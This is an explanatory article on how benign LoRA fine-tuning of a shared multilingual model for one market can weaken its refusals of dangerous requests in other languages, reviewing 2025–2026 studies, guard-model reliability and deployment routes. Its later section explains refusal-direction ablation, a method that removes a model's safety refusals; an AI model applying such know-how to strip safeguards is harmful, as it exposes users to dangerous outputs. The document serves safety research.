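# Who is accountable when fine-tuning a shared AI model for one market changes it for speakers of other languages

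## How can fine-tuning for one market reach speakers of other languages?

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing AI model on a smaller dataset to change how it behaves. Companies and governments use it to adapt language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to one market's products, laws and ways of addressing customers. Most start from a base model that another organisation has trained, which usually handles dozens of languages with the same parameters. Fine-tuning for speakers of one language can therefore change how the model answers speakers of another, including how readily it helps with dangerous requests. Researchers have only recently begun to measure such changes across languages, and it is not settled who should check for them or who is accountable for the harm if nobody does.

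Suppose an online retailer wants a customer-service assistant. It downloads an open multilingual model, whose weights (the numbers learned in training that determine its answers) anyone can copy and alter. The retailer fine-tunes the model on a couple of thousand harmless exchanges about returns, delivery times and lost passwords, all in English or Chinese because most of its customers write in one of those languages. Some customers write in Korean, and the model answers them in Korean, but nobody at the retailer has checked its Korean answers since the fine-tuning.

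The retailer is invented, but researchers have done a similar training run. *Lost in Refusal* (Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham, 2026) considers a business that wants a support assistant in English, Korean and Chinese. In one experiment, the researchers left out Korean and fine-tuned Tiny Aya Global, a small model from Cohere, on 1,747 harmless general instructions in English and Chinese. The measured safety of the model's Korean answers changed too. A run of similar size took them about 78 minutes on an Apple laptop. A real shop could not copy them exactly because Tiny Aya's licence forbids commercial use, but they repeated their main experiment on IBM's Granite 4.1 3B, which any shop could use under its permissive licence.

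Cohere, which trained and released the base model, is the model maker. The retailer is the fine-tuner, and it is also the deployer because it offers the assistant to customers. Often two firms divide those jobs, such as an agency that fine-tunes the model and a shop that runs the result. The law has its own names for these parties and divides their roles differently. The Korean-speaking customer is the affected user. The change in the Korean answers is a spillover, which is a change for people or in a language that the fine-tuning was not meant for.

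### What the languages share and what fine-tuning changes

A multilingual model is a single neural network that has learned from text in many languages. Cohere's *Tiny Aya* documentation lists 70 languages, including Korean, Chinese, Wolof and Zulu, for a model with 3.35 billion parameters (also called weights). Software splits the customer's question into fragments and turns each one into a list of numbers, called a vector. The vector then passes through a series of layers, which multiply it by large tables of weights. Vultr, a cloud company that hosts the model, lists 36 layers and vectors of 2,048 numbers on its *Tiny Aya Global* page. Korean and Chinese questions go through the same layers and use the same weights.

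Developers deliberately share one model across languages because seventy separate models would cost far more to train and store. Some languages also have so little written text that there would hardly be enough to train a separate model, but a shared model can apply what it has learned from other languages. *Tiny Aya* (Salamanca, Abagyan and colleagues, 2026) describes one globally balanced variant and three specialised for particular regions, and Cohere lists the same 70 languages for all four. A developer who picks the South Asia variant therefore still gets a model that takes questions in Korean.

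In full fine-tuning, the training procedure may adjust every weight. It shows the model an example question, compares the model's predictions with the desired answer, and nudges the weights so that the desired answer becomes more probable. That is expensive for a large model, and each result is as big as the original. Most small fine-tuners use a shortcut, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, developed at Microsoft. LoRA leaves the base weights alone and learns a compact correction to them:

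W′ = W + (α/r)BA

W is one of the model's weight matrices, with d rows and k columns. W′ is the matrix the model effectively uses after fine-tuning. The correction is the product BA of two thin matrices. B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is small, which limits how complicated the correction can be. The fine-tuner also picks a constant, α, that sets how strongly the correction counts. A starts with random numbers and B with zeros, so BA is zero and the model at first behaves exactly like the base model. Training then changes only A and B, leaving W frozen.

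A square matrix that fits Tiny Aya's vectors has 2,048 × 2,048 = 4,194,304 weights. Nikkumbh and colleagues used a rank of 16, so A and B each have 16 × 2,048 = 32,768 numbers. Together that makes 65,536, one sixty-fourth as many as in the full matrix. The team set α to 32, which doubles the correction (32/16 = 2). They trained such pairs for seven matrices in every layer, a total of 30.2 million numbers, or about 0.9% of the model. At two bytes per number, these fill a file of roughly 60 megabytes, compared with 6.7 gigabytes for the whole model. Such a file is called an adapter, and loading it with the base model changes how the model behaves.

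An adapter of under 1% can still affect the Korean customer, because the layer applies it to every input vector, whatever the language. For an input vector x, the layer now computes Wx + (α/r)BAx, which has no term for language. In the simplest case, r = 1, A is a single row a and B is a single column b. The adapter then adds b in an amount proportional to a·x, which measures how far the input lines up with a. Korean text is unaffected only where its vectors happen not to line up with a or, at rank 16, with any of the sixteen rows of A, and training on English and Chinese does nothing to make that happen.

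So under the formula, Korean answers can change, but we have to measure how much they change and whether they get worse. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) found that harmless training in languages such as Chinese or Portuguese shifted how models answered dangerous requests in English.

### Why a paid fine-tuning service does not change everyone's model

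One company's fine-tuning does not normally change the model for other companies. Many firms never download a model; they upload their examples to a cloud service and pay for the training. Microsoft uses LoRA for this and tells customers that their fine-tuned models are "available exclusively for your use" and that their training data will not go into foundation models without their permission. On its product page *Customize your applications*, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, similarly promises that customer data never trains the base models or reaches the companies that made them.

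These are vendors' own assurances, but they fit the way the technique works. The base weights stay frozen, and each customer's correction, called an adapter, is a separate file. *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?* (Kliukovkin, 2026) describes two ways to run an adapter. An operator can merge it into the model by adding BA into W, which adds no computation per word but requires a full copy of the model for that customer. Or the operator can keep a single copy of the base model in memory and compute each customer's BAx separately, so that the same chip can process requests from competing shops in the same batch, each with its own correction. Separate files also take far less storage. Hu and colleagues calculated that a hundred adapted versions of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, would take up about 354 gigabytes as one base model plus adapters, and 35 terabytes as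 full copies.

If our retailer had used such a service, a Korean speaker on another shop's website would get the same answers as before, even though both shops use the same base model. The change can reach people only through one of four routes.

### The four routes

| Route | Model maker | Fine-tuner | Deployer | Affected user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. One fine-tuned version serves several languages | Cohere, or whoever released the open model | The retailer | The retailer | Its Korean-speaking customers |
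| 2. The model maker puts one market's training into the common model | A company with one model for all countries | The same company | That company, and every firm that builds on the model | Speakers of any other language, anywhere |
| 3. Someone republishes an adapter or altered model and others reuse it | The maker of the original base model | The retailer, if it uploads its work, and anyone who trains it further | A second firm that downloads the result | The second firm's users |
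| 4. A newer version replaces the base model under an existing product | The company that issues the newer version | The model maker; also the retailer, if it reapplies its own training | The retailer, or its software vendor | Existing customers of a product that its operator may not have touched |

The simplest case is the retailer's, where one fine-tuned version answers every customer, including Korean speakers. An operator who keeps the adapter separate could send Korean questions to the base model and the rest through the adapter, but only if someone thinks to do so. Once the operator has merged the adapter, as Nikkumbh and colleagues did when they ran theirs on the laptop, that copy of the model has only the altered weights until someone subtracts the adapter's changes. The gap is harder to spot when two firms divide the work, because the agency knows which languages it trained on, the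 shop knows which languages its customers speak, and neither fact is alarming by itself.

A model maker can also do the market-specific training itself and put it into the model that everyone uses. Suppose Cohere added a large batch of Chinese customer service exchanges to the training of the next Tiny Aya Global to make it better at that work. This would affect the retailer's Korean customers as soon as the retailer moved to the new release, as well as the users of every other product on that model. Cohere actually issued separate variants for its regional training. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) likewise presents localised versions, including a pilot for students in Estonia, as systems that benefit from one global model.

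Customers' data can also end up in the shared model, but only with their consent. According to OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs*, fine-tuning data is not shared by default. An organisation that turns sharing on lets OpenAI use the data to inform the training of future models, and for one kind of fine-tuning it pays less to run the fine-tuned model. A few thousand exchanges from one shop would presumably have little effect on a future model. Training that a model maker deliberately adds for a market it considers important seems much more likely to cause a change that users elsewhere could notice.

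Republication needs no decision by the model maker. A 60-megabyte file is easy to upload, and the tools are simple. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) shows that a developer needs only two extra commands to switch on LoRA in a standard software library. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, hosts hundreds of thousands of LoRA adapters, by the count in *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (2026). If the retailer puts its adapter there, a travel agency in another country can load it to make the model polite and brief, and the agency's Korean customers also get the spillover. The travel agency has trained nothing, but if it blends the adapter with a second one, it has altered the weights. Until a law settles whether that makes it a fine-tuner, people can reasonably disagree.

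Models derived from a shared model can also have derivatives of their own. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced parentage among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. One of IBM's Granite 3.1 models had 146 descendants over five generations. Of its eighteen direct descendants, thirteen were compressed copies and five were fine-tunes, and all the later generations came from two of those fine-tunes. Those later models all started from whatever the two training runs had done to languages their developers were not thinking about.

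About a third of the models had no model card, the page on which an uploader describes a model and its limits. Laufer and colleagues found that cards tend to get shorter from a parent model to the models derived from it, and that the listed languages tend to narrow from many to English alone. This change is in the labels, so a model listed as English-only may still answer in Korean. The person who downloads it then has one less clue that its Korean should be checked.

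It is hard to estimate how many people this reaches, because download counts don't measure deployment. Downloads are also very uneven. In Kliukovkin's census of 7,051 public adapters for seven base models, 1% of the adapters accounted for 30% of the downloads. Most uploads probably affect nobody, but a few could affect a great many people.

Reuse can also fail because an adapter is applied to the wrong base model. The matrices A and B are a correction to one particular W, so there is no reason to expect them to work with a different one. Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026), in *Audit Before You Merge*, drew 80 public adapters at random and checked whether each belonged to the base model in question and changed the weights by more than a trivial amount. Only six (7.5%) passed. Of the adapters that loaded, 66% did not match the base model. One adapter offered for Llama 3.1, an open model from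 Meta, had been trained on the earlier Llama 3. Merging a set of adapters into Llama 3.1 lowered its score on a school mathematics test by 9.2 points, or by 21.7 points when the set included the mismatched adapter. The tests covered mathematics and programming, not safety in other languages, so the results are evidence that adapters are shared carelessly, but not evidence of spillover.

The last route is a change to the base model of a product that already has users. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for the Brussels research centre CERRE, gives the example of software that ranks job applicants. The vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside it with a newer one, and the accuracy of the rankings changes although the employer has done nothing. Another of Schnurr's examples is a hospital with several linked AI systems. One scores patients' risk before surgery,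 and its supplier recalibrates it on more recent patients, making it more accurate for the elderly. A second system uses that score as an input and raises the alarm when patients on the ward get worse. It may now perform worse even though nobody has changed it.

Both examples are hypothetical and neither concerns language, but the retailer's position is much the same. Suppose it rents its base model instead of downloading it, and the model maker replaces the old version with a new one. The new version may be better in English and Chinese but only different in Korean. The retailer's old adapter doesn't match the new model, so the retailer has to repeat the fine-tuning or, if it is careless, reuse the old adapter. Such a mismatch is plausible. Of four public adapters that Aharon and colleagues considered for version 0.3 of Mistral's 7B model, two declared version 0.1 or 0.2 as their base. Either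 way, customers now use a combination of base model and fine-tuning that did not exist when anyone last tested the assistant.

These routes can also combine. A firm may take a newer base model that has been trained further for one large market, and add an adapter that an outside developer built for the older version. If the firm's assistant then gives a Korean speaker a dangerous answer, three organisations helped produce the answer, and the speaker has probably heard only of the firm.

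## Does harmless fine-tuning in one language make a model less safe in others?

Harmless fine-tuning in one language can make a model less safe in others, at least among small open models. But the same data can make one model more likely to help with dangerous requests and another less likely, and the change can be large in one language and undetectable in another. Earlier research, which *TamperBench* (2026) draws on for one of its tests, found that deliberately harmful fine-tuning in one language can compromise a model's safety in all languages. The evidence on harmless data is newer and comes mainly from two studies, published in June and November 2026.

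In both studies, researchers send a model a fixed list of dangerous requests, fine-tune it on harmless examples, then send the same list again and compare the results. There are too many answers for people to read, so another AI model labels them. Hawkins and colleagues report a compliance rate, the share of requests that the model goes along with. Nikkumbh and colleagues report a flagged rate, the share of answers that a classifier called a guard labels unsafe or controversial. Neither rate shows how many answers could help someone do harm, because a model can go along with a dangerous request and still give an answer too vague or wrong to be useful.

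### Training in nine languages, testing in English

Hawkins and colleagues fine-tuned two sizes each of three open models, Meta's Llama 3.2, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3. The six models have between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. The team had another model write 1,000 English examples, checked by hand that none related to safety, and translated them into Chinese, Danish, Greek, Hindi, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish and Tagalog. They trained every combination of model and language with three random seeds. Repeating a training run with different seeds, which set its arbitrary choices, shows how much of a result is due to chance. They did this with both one and three passes through the data, producing 324 fine-tuned models. The six originals and 27 extra models for checking the settings bring the total to 357.

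Each model then received 440 dangerous requests on 44 topics, in English and in the language it was trained in. A model trained in Hindi, for example, was tested in Hindi and English, but not in Greek. Only the English answers of models trained in another language therefore concern spillover.

Llama-3.2-3B showed the most consistent harmful spillover. After fine-tuning in any of the nine languages, it complied with more of the harmful English requests. Its compliance in the fine-tuning language rose for only four of the nine (English, Hindi, Portuguese and Spanish). Harmless examples in Danish or Greek, for instance, made the model less safe in English but not in the language of the examples.

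For the smallest model in each family, Hawkins and colleagues give exact figures for three training languages and two strengths of training. These are the shares of English requests that each model complied with:

| Model | Strength of training | Before | After English training | After Portuguese training | After Hindi training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | strong | 30.2% | 65.5% | 72.0% | 76.8% |
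| Gemma-3-1B | milder | 30.2% | 44.1% | 36.8% | 44.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | strong | 34.5% | 38.4% | 49.5% | 50.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | milder | 34.5% | 35.0% | 42.1% | 43.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | strong | 83.2% | 69.8% | 72.5% | 36.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | milder | 83.2% | 66.8% | 68.6% | 46.0% |

Gemma-3-1B initially complied with fewer than a third of the English requests, but after strong training on harmless Hindi it complied with about three quarters. At that strength, Hindi and Portuguese examples weakened the English answers of both Gemma and Llama more than English examples did.

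By contrast, Qwen3-0.6B's compliance with harmful requests fell after training in every language except Chinese, though the model was not very cautious to begin with. This may not be an improvement, because the model also complied with fewer harmless requests, and Hawkins and colleagues suspect that the training damaged it. When they tried five passes through the data, compliance often dropped to zero, but a model that can no longer answer coherently would also score well on this kind of test.

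The size of the spillover depends heavily on the strength of training. The strong setting multiplies the LoRA correction by 8 and the milder one by 2. Hawkins and colleagues used the strong setting in their main experiments so that the models would adapt quickly to a small dataset and show the risks clearly. With Portuguese training, the milder setting reduces Gemma-3-1B's rise in English from 41.8 points to 6.6. The direction of change stays the same in every row of the table, so the spillover also occurs without extreme settings. However, a developer who uses milder training should not expect changes as large as those in the main experiments.

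After fine-tuning in Portuguese, Gemma-3-4B complied with four times as many dangerous requests in Portuguese as before. This figure, the study's most quoted, measures a change in the language of the fine-tuning rather than spillover into others. But the same model generally complied with fewer dangerous requests in English after training in other languages, so a developer who retested only in English would probably have concluded that it had become safer.

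A test of general ability would not have helped either. Hawkins and colleagues gave all their models a short version of a standard knowledge test and compared the scores with compliance in English. In Gemma-3-1B, the two tended to rise together. In Llama-3.2-1B, compliance rose while scores fell, and in most of the others, compliance fell while scores held steady or improved. The amount of online text in the training language was not a statistically significant predictor of the change in English compliance in any of the six models.

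Translation is a weak point in part of this evidence. For every language but English, the team translated the requests by machine and had native speakers correct them. It then translated the models' answers back into English so that an English-language judge could label them. Reviewers found 91% to 99% of these back-translations accurate for six languages, but only 74% for Irish and Tagalog. The fourfold rise in Portuguese depends on translation, though at 94% accuracy, mistranslation is unlikely to explain much of it. The spillover results don't depend on translation, because the requests were in English and so were the answers, except in a few cases where a model answered in the language it was fine-tuned in.

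### The Korean answers

The retailer's Korean customers write in a language that is neither English nor in the training data. Hawkins and colleagues did not test this situation, but Nikkumbh and colleagues did. In their main experiment, they fine-tuned Tiny Aya Global on 600 harmless instructions, each in English, Korean and Chinese (1,800 rows in total). They used three seeds and tested the model on 291 dangerous requests before and after fine-tuning.

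They also preregistered the study, writing down their predictions before running the evaluations so that they could not later present the most striking result as the one they had been looking for. They predicted that the flagged rate would rise more in Korean than in English, and that the model would refuse fewer requests in Swahili, which was never in the training data. A third prediction concerned a repair. All three held with every seed, but the team had already seen the outcome for one seed, so only the other two were real tests. Everything else in the paper is exploratory, and the researchers did not correct for the large number of checks they ran.

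| Language | In the training data | Change in flagged rate, in points | Who has checked the guard in this language |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | yes | +0.9 (not detected) | the team; two outside readers on a small sample |
| Korean | yes | +12.7 | the team; three outside readers |
| Chinese | yes | +4.4 | the team |
| Thai | no | +11.7 | nobody |
| Javanese | no | +9.4 | nobody |
| Vietnamese | no | +8.1 | nobody |
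| Swahili | no | +0.3 (not detected) | the team, from an English translation; too many errors |

In Korean, the flagged rate rose from 5.2% to 17.9%, or from about 15 of the 291 answers to about 52. Much of the rise was in answers the guard labelled unsafe, which is more serious than controversial. The unsafe share alone rose from 2.7% to 12.7%. "Not detected" means that the 95% confidence interval includes zero. For English, the interval runs from a fall of 1.8 points to a rise of 3.8, so a small rise is possible, but one much smaller than in Korean.

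Poor Korean examples might have caused this, since seven of 30 Korean rows had failed the team's own quality check. But the Korean flagged rate was about the same in the run without any Korean, which resembles the retailer's case. It was 18.2%, 18.6% and 18.2% with the three seeds.

Smaller runs in a single language gave similar results. Training on 600 rows of Chinese alone raised the Korean rate by 11.6 points. Training on 600 rows of English alone raised the Korean rate by 8.0 points and the English rate by only 0.4. A developer who trained and retested only in English would therefore have seen almost no change, even though the Korean answers had become markedly worse by the guard's count.

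The result also held in several variations of the experiment. The Korean rate rose by 9.4 points with a different training set of 519 rows that people had written or edited, and by 10.1 points in a regional variant of Tiny Aya. With a second list of 200 dangerous requests, it rose by 10.5 points, but the Chinese rate rose by 11.8. Korean therefore isn't uniquely vulnerable, and which language is affected most may depend on the list of requests.

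The strength of training is a fair objection here too. Nikkumbh and colleagues multiplied the LoRA correction by 2, as Hawkins and colleagues did in their milder setting, but used a learning rate (the size of each training step) four times as high. They also made three passes through the data. Multiplying the LoRA multiplier by the learning rate, which Hawkins and colleagues use as a rough measure of strength, gives 0.0004 in both studies. But when Nikkumbh and colleagues halved the learning rate for one seed, the Korean rate still rose by 13.1 points, compared with 14.1 at the usual setting.

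Another possible explanation is that the training damaged the model. Its score for ordinary helpfulness fell from 6.32 to 5.89 on a scale from 1 to 7. To see whether the flagged rate would rise even when the fine-tuning succeeded, the team trained the model to summarise news articles in one sentence, using 400 articles each in English, Korean and Chinese. Its summaries became much closer to human-written ones, partly because they got shorter, but the Korean flagged rate still rose by 4.5 points. The general score also fell, so some damage may contribute to the rise. But random changes to the weights, as large as those from the original fine-tuning, did not raise the flagged rate.

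### How far the guard can be trusted

All the figures in the last table are based on one guard's labels. Fine-tuning changes how a model writes as well as what it will write about. In the Korean experiment, 34% of the original model's answers reached the length limit, compared with 8% after fine-tuning with one of the seeds. If such changes in style affect the guard's labels, part or all of the measured change in safety is not real.

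A change of style alone can make a guard miss many more harmful answers. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 100 answers, half of them harmful, as bullet points, news reports and stories. Human readers gave the rewritten answers almost exactly the same labels as the originals. One widely used guard missed 12% of the harmful answers in their original form and 36% when they were rewritten as stories. Another went from missing 50% to missing 70%. Bullet points made hardly any difference, and Meta's Llama Guard 3 stayed fairly steady across all the styles. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that AI judges also perform worse on a different model from the one they were validated on. A fine-tuned model is a different model in this sense, so a guard that was accurate before the fine-tuning may not be accurate after it.

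Nikkumbh and colleagues checked their guard model, Qwen3Guard, in three ways. First, they labelled 120 answers themselves without seeing its labels, and required the two sets of labels to match on at least 80% of the answers in each language. Qwen3Guard passed comfortably in English and Chinese, only just passed in Korean with 24 matches out of 30, and failed in Swahili. Three other guard models did worse in Korean, matching on between 18 and 22 of the 30 answers, so the team had no reliable second guard to repeat the measurement with.

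People then read the Korean answers without knowing which came from the fine-tuned model. One of the paper's authors did this twice for Tiny Aya. On 94 requests, the author marked 1 answer unsafe before fine-tuning and 5 after. On another 145, the counts were 5 before and 11 after. Neither rise is large enough to rule out chance. Three native Korean speakers from outside the team also read answers, one to 225 of the requests and the other two to 150, and each found a clear rise. Adjusted to represent all 291 requests, their estimates of the rise were 6.0, 9.6 and 10.4 points. The guard's figure for the same seed was 14.1.

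So people found a rise about 40% to 75% as large as the guard reported, or six to ten more unsafe answers per hundred dangerous requests instead of fourteen. Two of the outside readers also marked answers to 40 English requests and, like the guard, found no increase. This makes it less likely that they were just judging the fine-tuned model's writing style more strictly. But the team had not preregistered the last two readings, all the readings cover a single seed, and the readers differed in what they counted as unsafe: on the same 150 requests, one marked 26 of the original model's answers unsafe and another marked 12.

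The remaining check used harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen program. A guard that responds only to harm should flag about as many of these answers after fine-tuning as before, but in Korean it flagged 5.5 points more. If that whole increase is a reaction to style, and the same reaction inflated the count for dangerous requests, the true Korean rise would be 7.2 points instead of 12.7. The subtraction is crude, because nobody read these answers and a model that refuses less will answer more of these questions, perhaps sometimes badly. The result is still within the range that the human readers found. In the news-summary experiment, the guard flagged no more answers to the harmless Korean questions than before, so the 4.5-point Korean rise in that experiment may not need this correction, although nobody has read those answers either.

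The result was less clear for the second model family. On IBM's Granite 4.1 3B, the guard's flagged rate in Korean rose from 19.2% to 40.3%. There was again no detected change in English, and the Korean rate again rose by a similar amount without Korean training data. But the guard's flagged rate for answers to harmless Korean questions also rose, by 13.1 points, so most of the increase could be a reaction to style. The author who read the Granite answers marked 83 of 150 unsafe before the fine-tuning and 84 after it. The first outside reader marked 9 of 75 unsafe before and 14 after, a difference that could be chance. The other two outside readers found a clear increase, from 9 to 20 of 50 and from 7 to 15 of 49.

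Nikkumbh and colleagues call the Granite rise likely but not established. The author's reading probably deserves the least weight of the four, because the author called 57 of the 100 answers that all four marked unsafe, while the others called between 20 and 29 unsafe. A rater who already marks more than half of the answers unsafe has less room to notice a deterioration. Even so, two clear readings on 50 requests are weak evidence.

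The guard's verdicts in Thai, Vietnamese and Javanese have had no such check, although these languages are the closest parallel to the case of the retailer's Korean customers because none of them was in any training set. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 guards and general models on seven Southeast Asian languages, including Thai and Vietnamese, using translations that people had corrected. On a 100-point measure of how well a guard identifies harmful answers, the average score was 5.7 points lower in these languages than for the same answers in English. This loss is modest, so the rises in Thai and Vietnamese are probably at least partly real, but the benchmark does not show how much of them would remain if people checked the answers, and it did not cover Javanese.

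The small change in the flagged rate for Swahili does not show that fine-tuning left the model as safe as before. The model refused 50.9% of the dangerous Swahili requests before fine-tuning and 9.3 percentage points fewer afterwards, as the team had predicted. The guard flagged hardly any more answers, either because the additional ones were harmless, perhaps because the model's Swahili is too poor to be useful, or because the guard could not detect harmful Swahili. The team translated the unflagged answers into English and ran the guard again. This raised the flagged rate to 17.9% for the original model and to between 25.1% and 29.2% for the fine-tuned ones. Nobody checked the translations, but the result suggests that the guard had been missing harmful answers.

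Shin and Hwang (2026) found the same difficulty in *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety*. They had two AI judges label the same set of Swahili answers from a Llama model. One labelled 55.9% of them unsafe, while the other, a version of Qwen3Guard, labelled 14.7% unsafe. On Korean answers from the same model, the two judges' figures were less than two percentage points apart.

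### Larger models and regional models

Most of the evidence so far concerns models small enough to run on a laptop. Hawkins and colleagues also ran a short experiment in which they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen models of 8 and 14 billion parameters in English and Hindi at the milder setting. The results were again mixed. Llama complied with more English requests after either fine-tune, with a smaller increase after Hindi, while the Qwen models complied with fewer. Spillover from Hindi to English therefore occurred in an 8-billion-parameter model, but the evidence comes from only one model and one pair of languages.

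Shin and Hwang used models of about the same size and far more data. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on 70,000 to 80,000 ordinary instructions in one language at a time, then tested each model in that language. The share of Korean answers that Qwen3Guard rated unsafe rose from 36.1% to 54.8% for Llama and from 11.0% to 40.1% for Qwen. In Bengali and Swahili, it rose by about three percentage points or less in both models. Llama's learning rate for Korean was at least six times as high as for the other languages, which may explain some of the gap. But Qwen's learning rate was the same for Korean, Bengali and Telugu, and the unsafe share still changed most in Korean.

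These changes were measured in the language used for training, so they are not spillover. They do show that harmless fine-tuning can seriously weaken the safety of a model with twice as many parameters as the largest in the main experiments. Compliance mostly fell for Qwen models in the Hawkins study, but these results show that a family of models that becomes more cautious in one experiment can become much less cautious in another, so a developer can't rely on a family's reputation for caution.

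Many organisations use a model already adapted to their region rather than fine-tuning a general one themselves. The evidence on these regional models is thin and indirect. *IndoSafety* (Azmi, Al Kautsar and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on risky requests in Indonesian, with GPT-4o as the judge. Sailor2-8B, a Southeast Asian model derived from Qwen2.5, gave unsafe answers to 36.7% of the requests, compared with 21.1% for Qwen2.5-7B. For SahabatAI, an Indonesian model derived from Google's Gemma 2, the rate was 19.3%, compared with 5.2% for Gemma 2.

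SEA-LION, a Southeast Asian model, did better than Llama-3.1-8B, at 13.3% against 24.4%. Azmi and colleagues list the Llama-derived version of SEA-LION but label the result as coming from a 9-billion-parameter version, so Llama-3.1-8B may not be the parent of the model tested. All three comparisons are between finished products, and the developers of a regional model may have added safety training or made many other changes. The tests were also in a language the models were meant for. The comparisons therefore cannot show whether adapting a model to Indonesia changed its answers in, for example, Korean.

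Azmi and colleagues also tested Sailor2 before and after fine-tuning it on about 2,000 examples of safe answers in formal Indonesian. Out of 500 requests in each language, its unsafe answers fell from 196 to 45 in Javanese and from 178 to 45 in Sundanese, although neither language was in the training data. The result does not bear directly on customer-service data, because both languages are related to Indonesian and the training was meant to improve safety. But it fits with the idea that what a model learns about refusing in one language can make it more or less safe in others.

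None of these experiments fine-tuned a model with more than 14 billion parameters. It is unknown whether the large commercial models behind the best-known chatbots change in the same way when a customer fine-tunes them.

### Political slant and tone

Changes in a model's political leanings can carry over between languages more evenly than changes in its safety. In *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-3B, a small Microsoft model, towards left-wing or right-wing views, using statements from English-language party manifestos. They then tested the models' responses to 239 political statements from European voting guides in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. The opinions shifted by nearly the same amount in all five languages. Training towards the right had a stronger effect because the models already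 leaned left.

After training, the models' answers on most policy issues did not differ significantly between languages. The main exception was Llama's answers about the welfare state after right-wing training. Weeber and colleagues also had the models write opinionated texts, and the slant appeared there as well as in the yes-or-no answers.

So if a company trained a shared model on one country's political material, readers in a neighbouring country could get the same slant in their own language. But the researchers set out to change the models' opinions, which an ordinary fine-tuner does not, so their experiment doesn't show that training on customer-service exchanges would shift a model's politics at all. They also tested only two models and five Western languages with plenty of text available. They cite an earlier study of cultural values, by Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova (2024), in which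 the changes did differ between languages.

There is even less evidence on tone. None of these studies measured whether training a model to be brisk or chatty in English has the same effect in Korean, where the wrong level of politeness can offend a customer. The even spread of political opinions across languages makes it plausible that tone would carry over too, but this would need testing.

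## Why does the change travel, and can it be contained?

Fine-tuning probably changes refusals in other languages because a multilingual model handles refusal in much the same way in all of them. Researchers have measured the parts of this explanation separately, but the full link between altered weights and an unsafe Korean answer is still an inference. Developers can undo much of the measured change, but doing so usually makes the model refuse more harmless questions too.

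### How languages share a refusal mechanism

A model's inner layers often represent meaning in a similar way whatever the language. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) matched the vectors inside four large models to the closest words. While Llama 3.1 70B was writing French sentences about a boat on a lake, the vectors in its inner layers were closest to the English words "water", "lake" and "sun" before the French words came out. When the models wrote in Mandarin, between 41% and 71% of the words passed through English first, with the lowest share in Aya-23-35B, an older relative of Tiny Aya. The sharing is only partial. Grammatical words mostly skipped the English stage in Aya and Llama, and the vectors for a single concept differed somewhat between languages.

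Refusal also seems to depend on something that languages share. Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 how to find it in English. They gave a model harmful and harmless requests and compared its vectors at one layer:

v = (average vector for harmful requests) − (average vector for harmless requests)

This v is called the refusal direction. If u is v scaled to length one, then u·h measures how strongly a vector h points towards refusal. Replacing h with h − (u·h)u removes the part of h that lies along u, which makes the model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. Adding more of u makes the model refuse more often.

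Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, tried this in 14 languages, including Korean. Removing the direction found with English requests made models comply with many more harmful requests in the other languages. Removing directions found with German, Chinese or Thai requests also raised compliance, to around 90% or more.

Languages share a refusal direction less strongly when the model rarely refuses harmful requests in them. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) found that Qwen2.5-14B complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. Bashkir and Tajik speakers therefore have little protection for fine-tuning to remove. Adding the English direction lowered compliance to 1% in Belarusian, but only to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik.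 Directions from Bashkir or Tajik requests did not reliably change refusals in any language, including their own.

### How fine-tuning could weaken refusals unequally

Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, tracked the refusal direction in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 while fine-tuning them on reasoning problems and ordinary conversations. The direction drifted steadily from its starting point, most sharply early in training. To test whether this mattered, they penalized changes in how far the training examples' vectors pointed along the original direction. A moderate penalty reduced both the drift and the loss of safety without making the model worse at its task. A penalty about ten times as strong made the model safer still, but worse at the task. This is good evidence that the drift causes some of the loss of safety, though the experiment was not designed to compare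 languages.

The LoRA formula shows how such a drift could reach a language that is absent from the training data. The adapter adds (α/r)BAx to the output of a weight matrix. Where that output feeds directly into the vector that carries refusal, the refusal component changes by

(α/r) u·(BAx)

Korean and English inputs go through the same A and B. If the two languages also share u, and A produces similar outputs for both, training that lowers this number for English requests will also lower it for Korean ones.

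Even if fine-tuning shifts every language by the same amount, the results can differ between languages. Suppose a model refuses whenever the refusal component is above 5, and that dangerous requests typically score 9 in English and 6 in Korean. If fine-tuning lowers every score by 2, the model still refuses the typical English request, which now scores 7, but answers the Korean one, which scores 4.

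Those numbers are invented, but models often do start with weaker refusals in Korean. In Wang and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.9% of harmful requests in English and 29.2% in Korean before any intervention. They also found that models separate harmful from harmless requests less cleanly in other languages than in English. This weaker separation can't be the whole explanation, because by their measure Llama separated the requests better in Yoruba than in German, yet it complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German.

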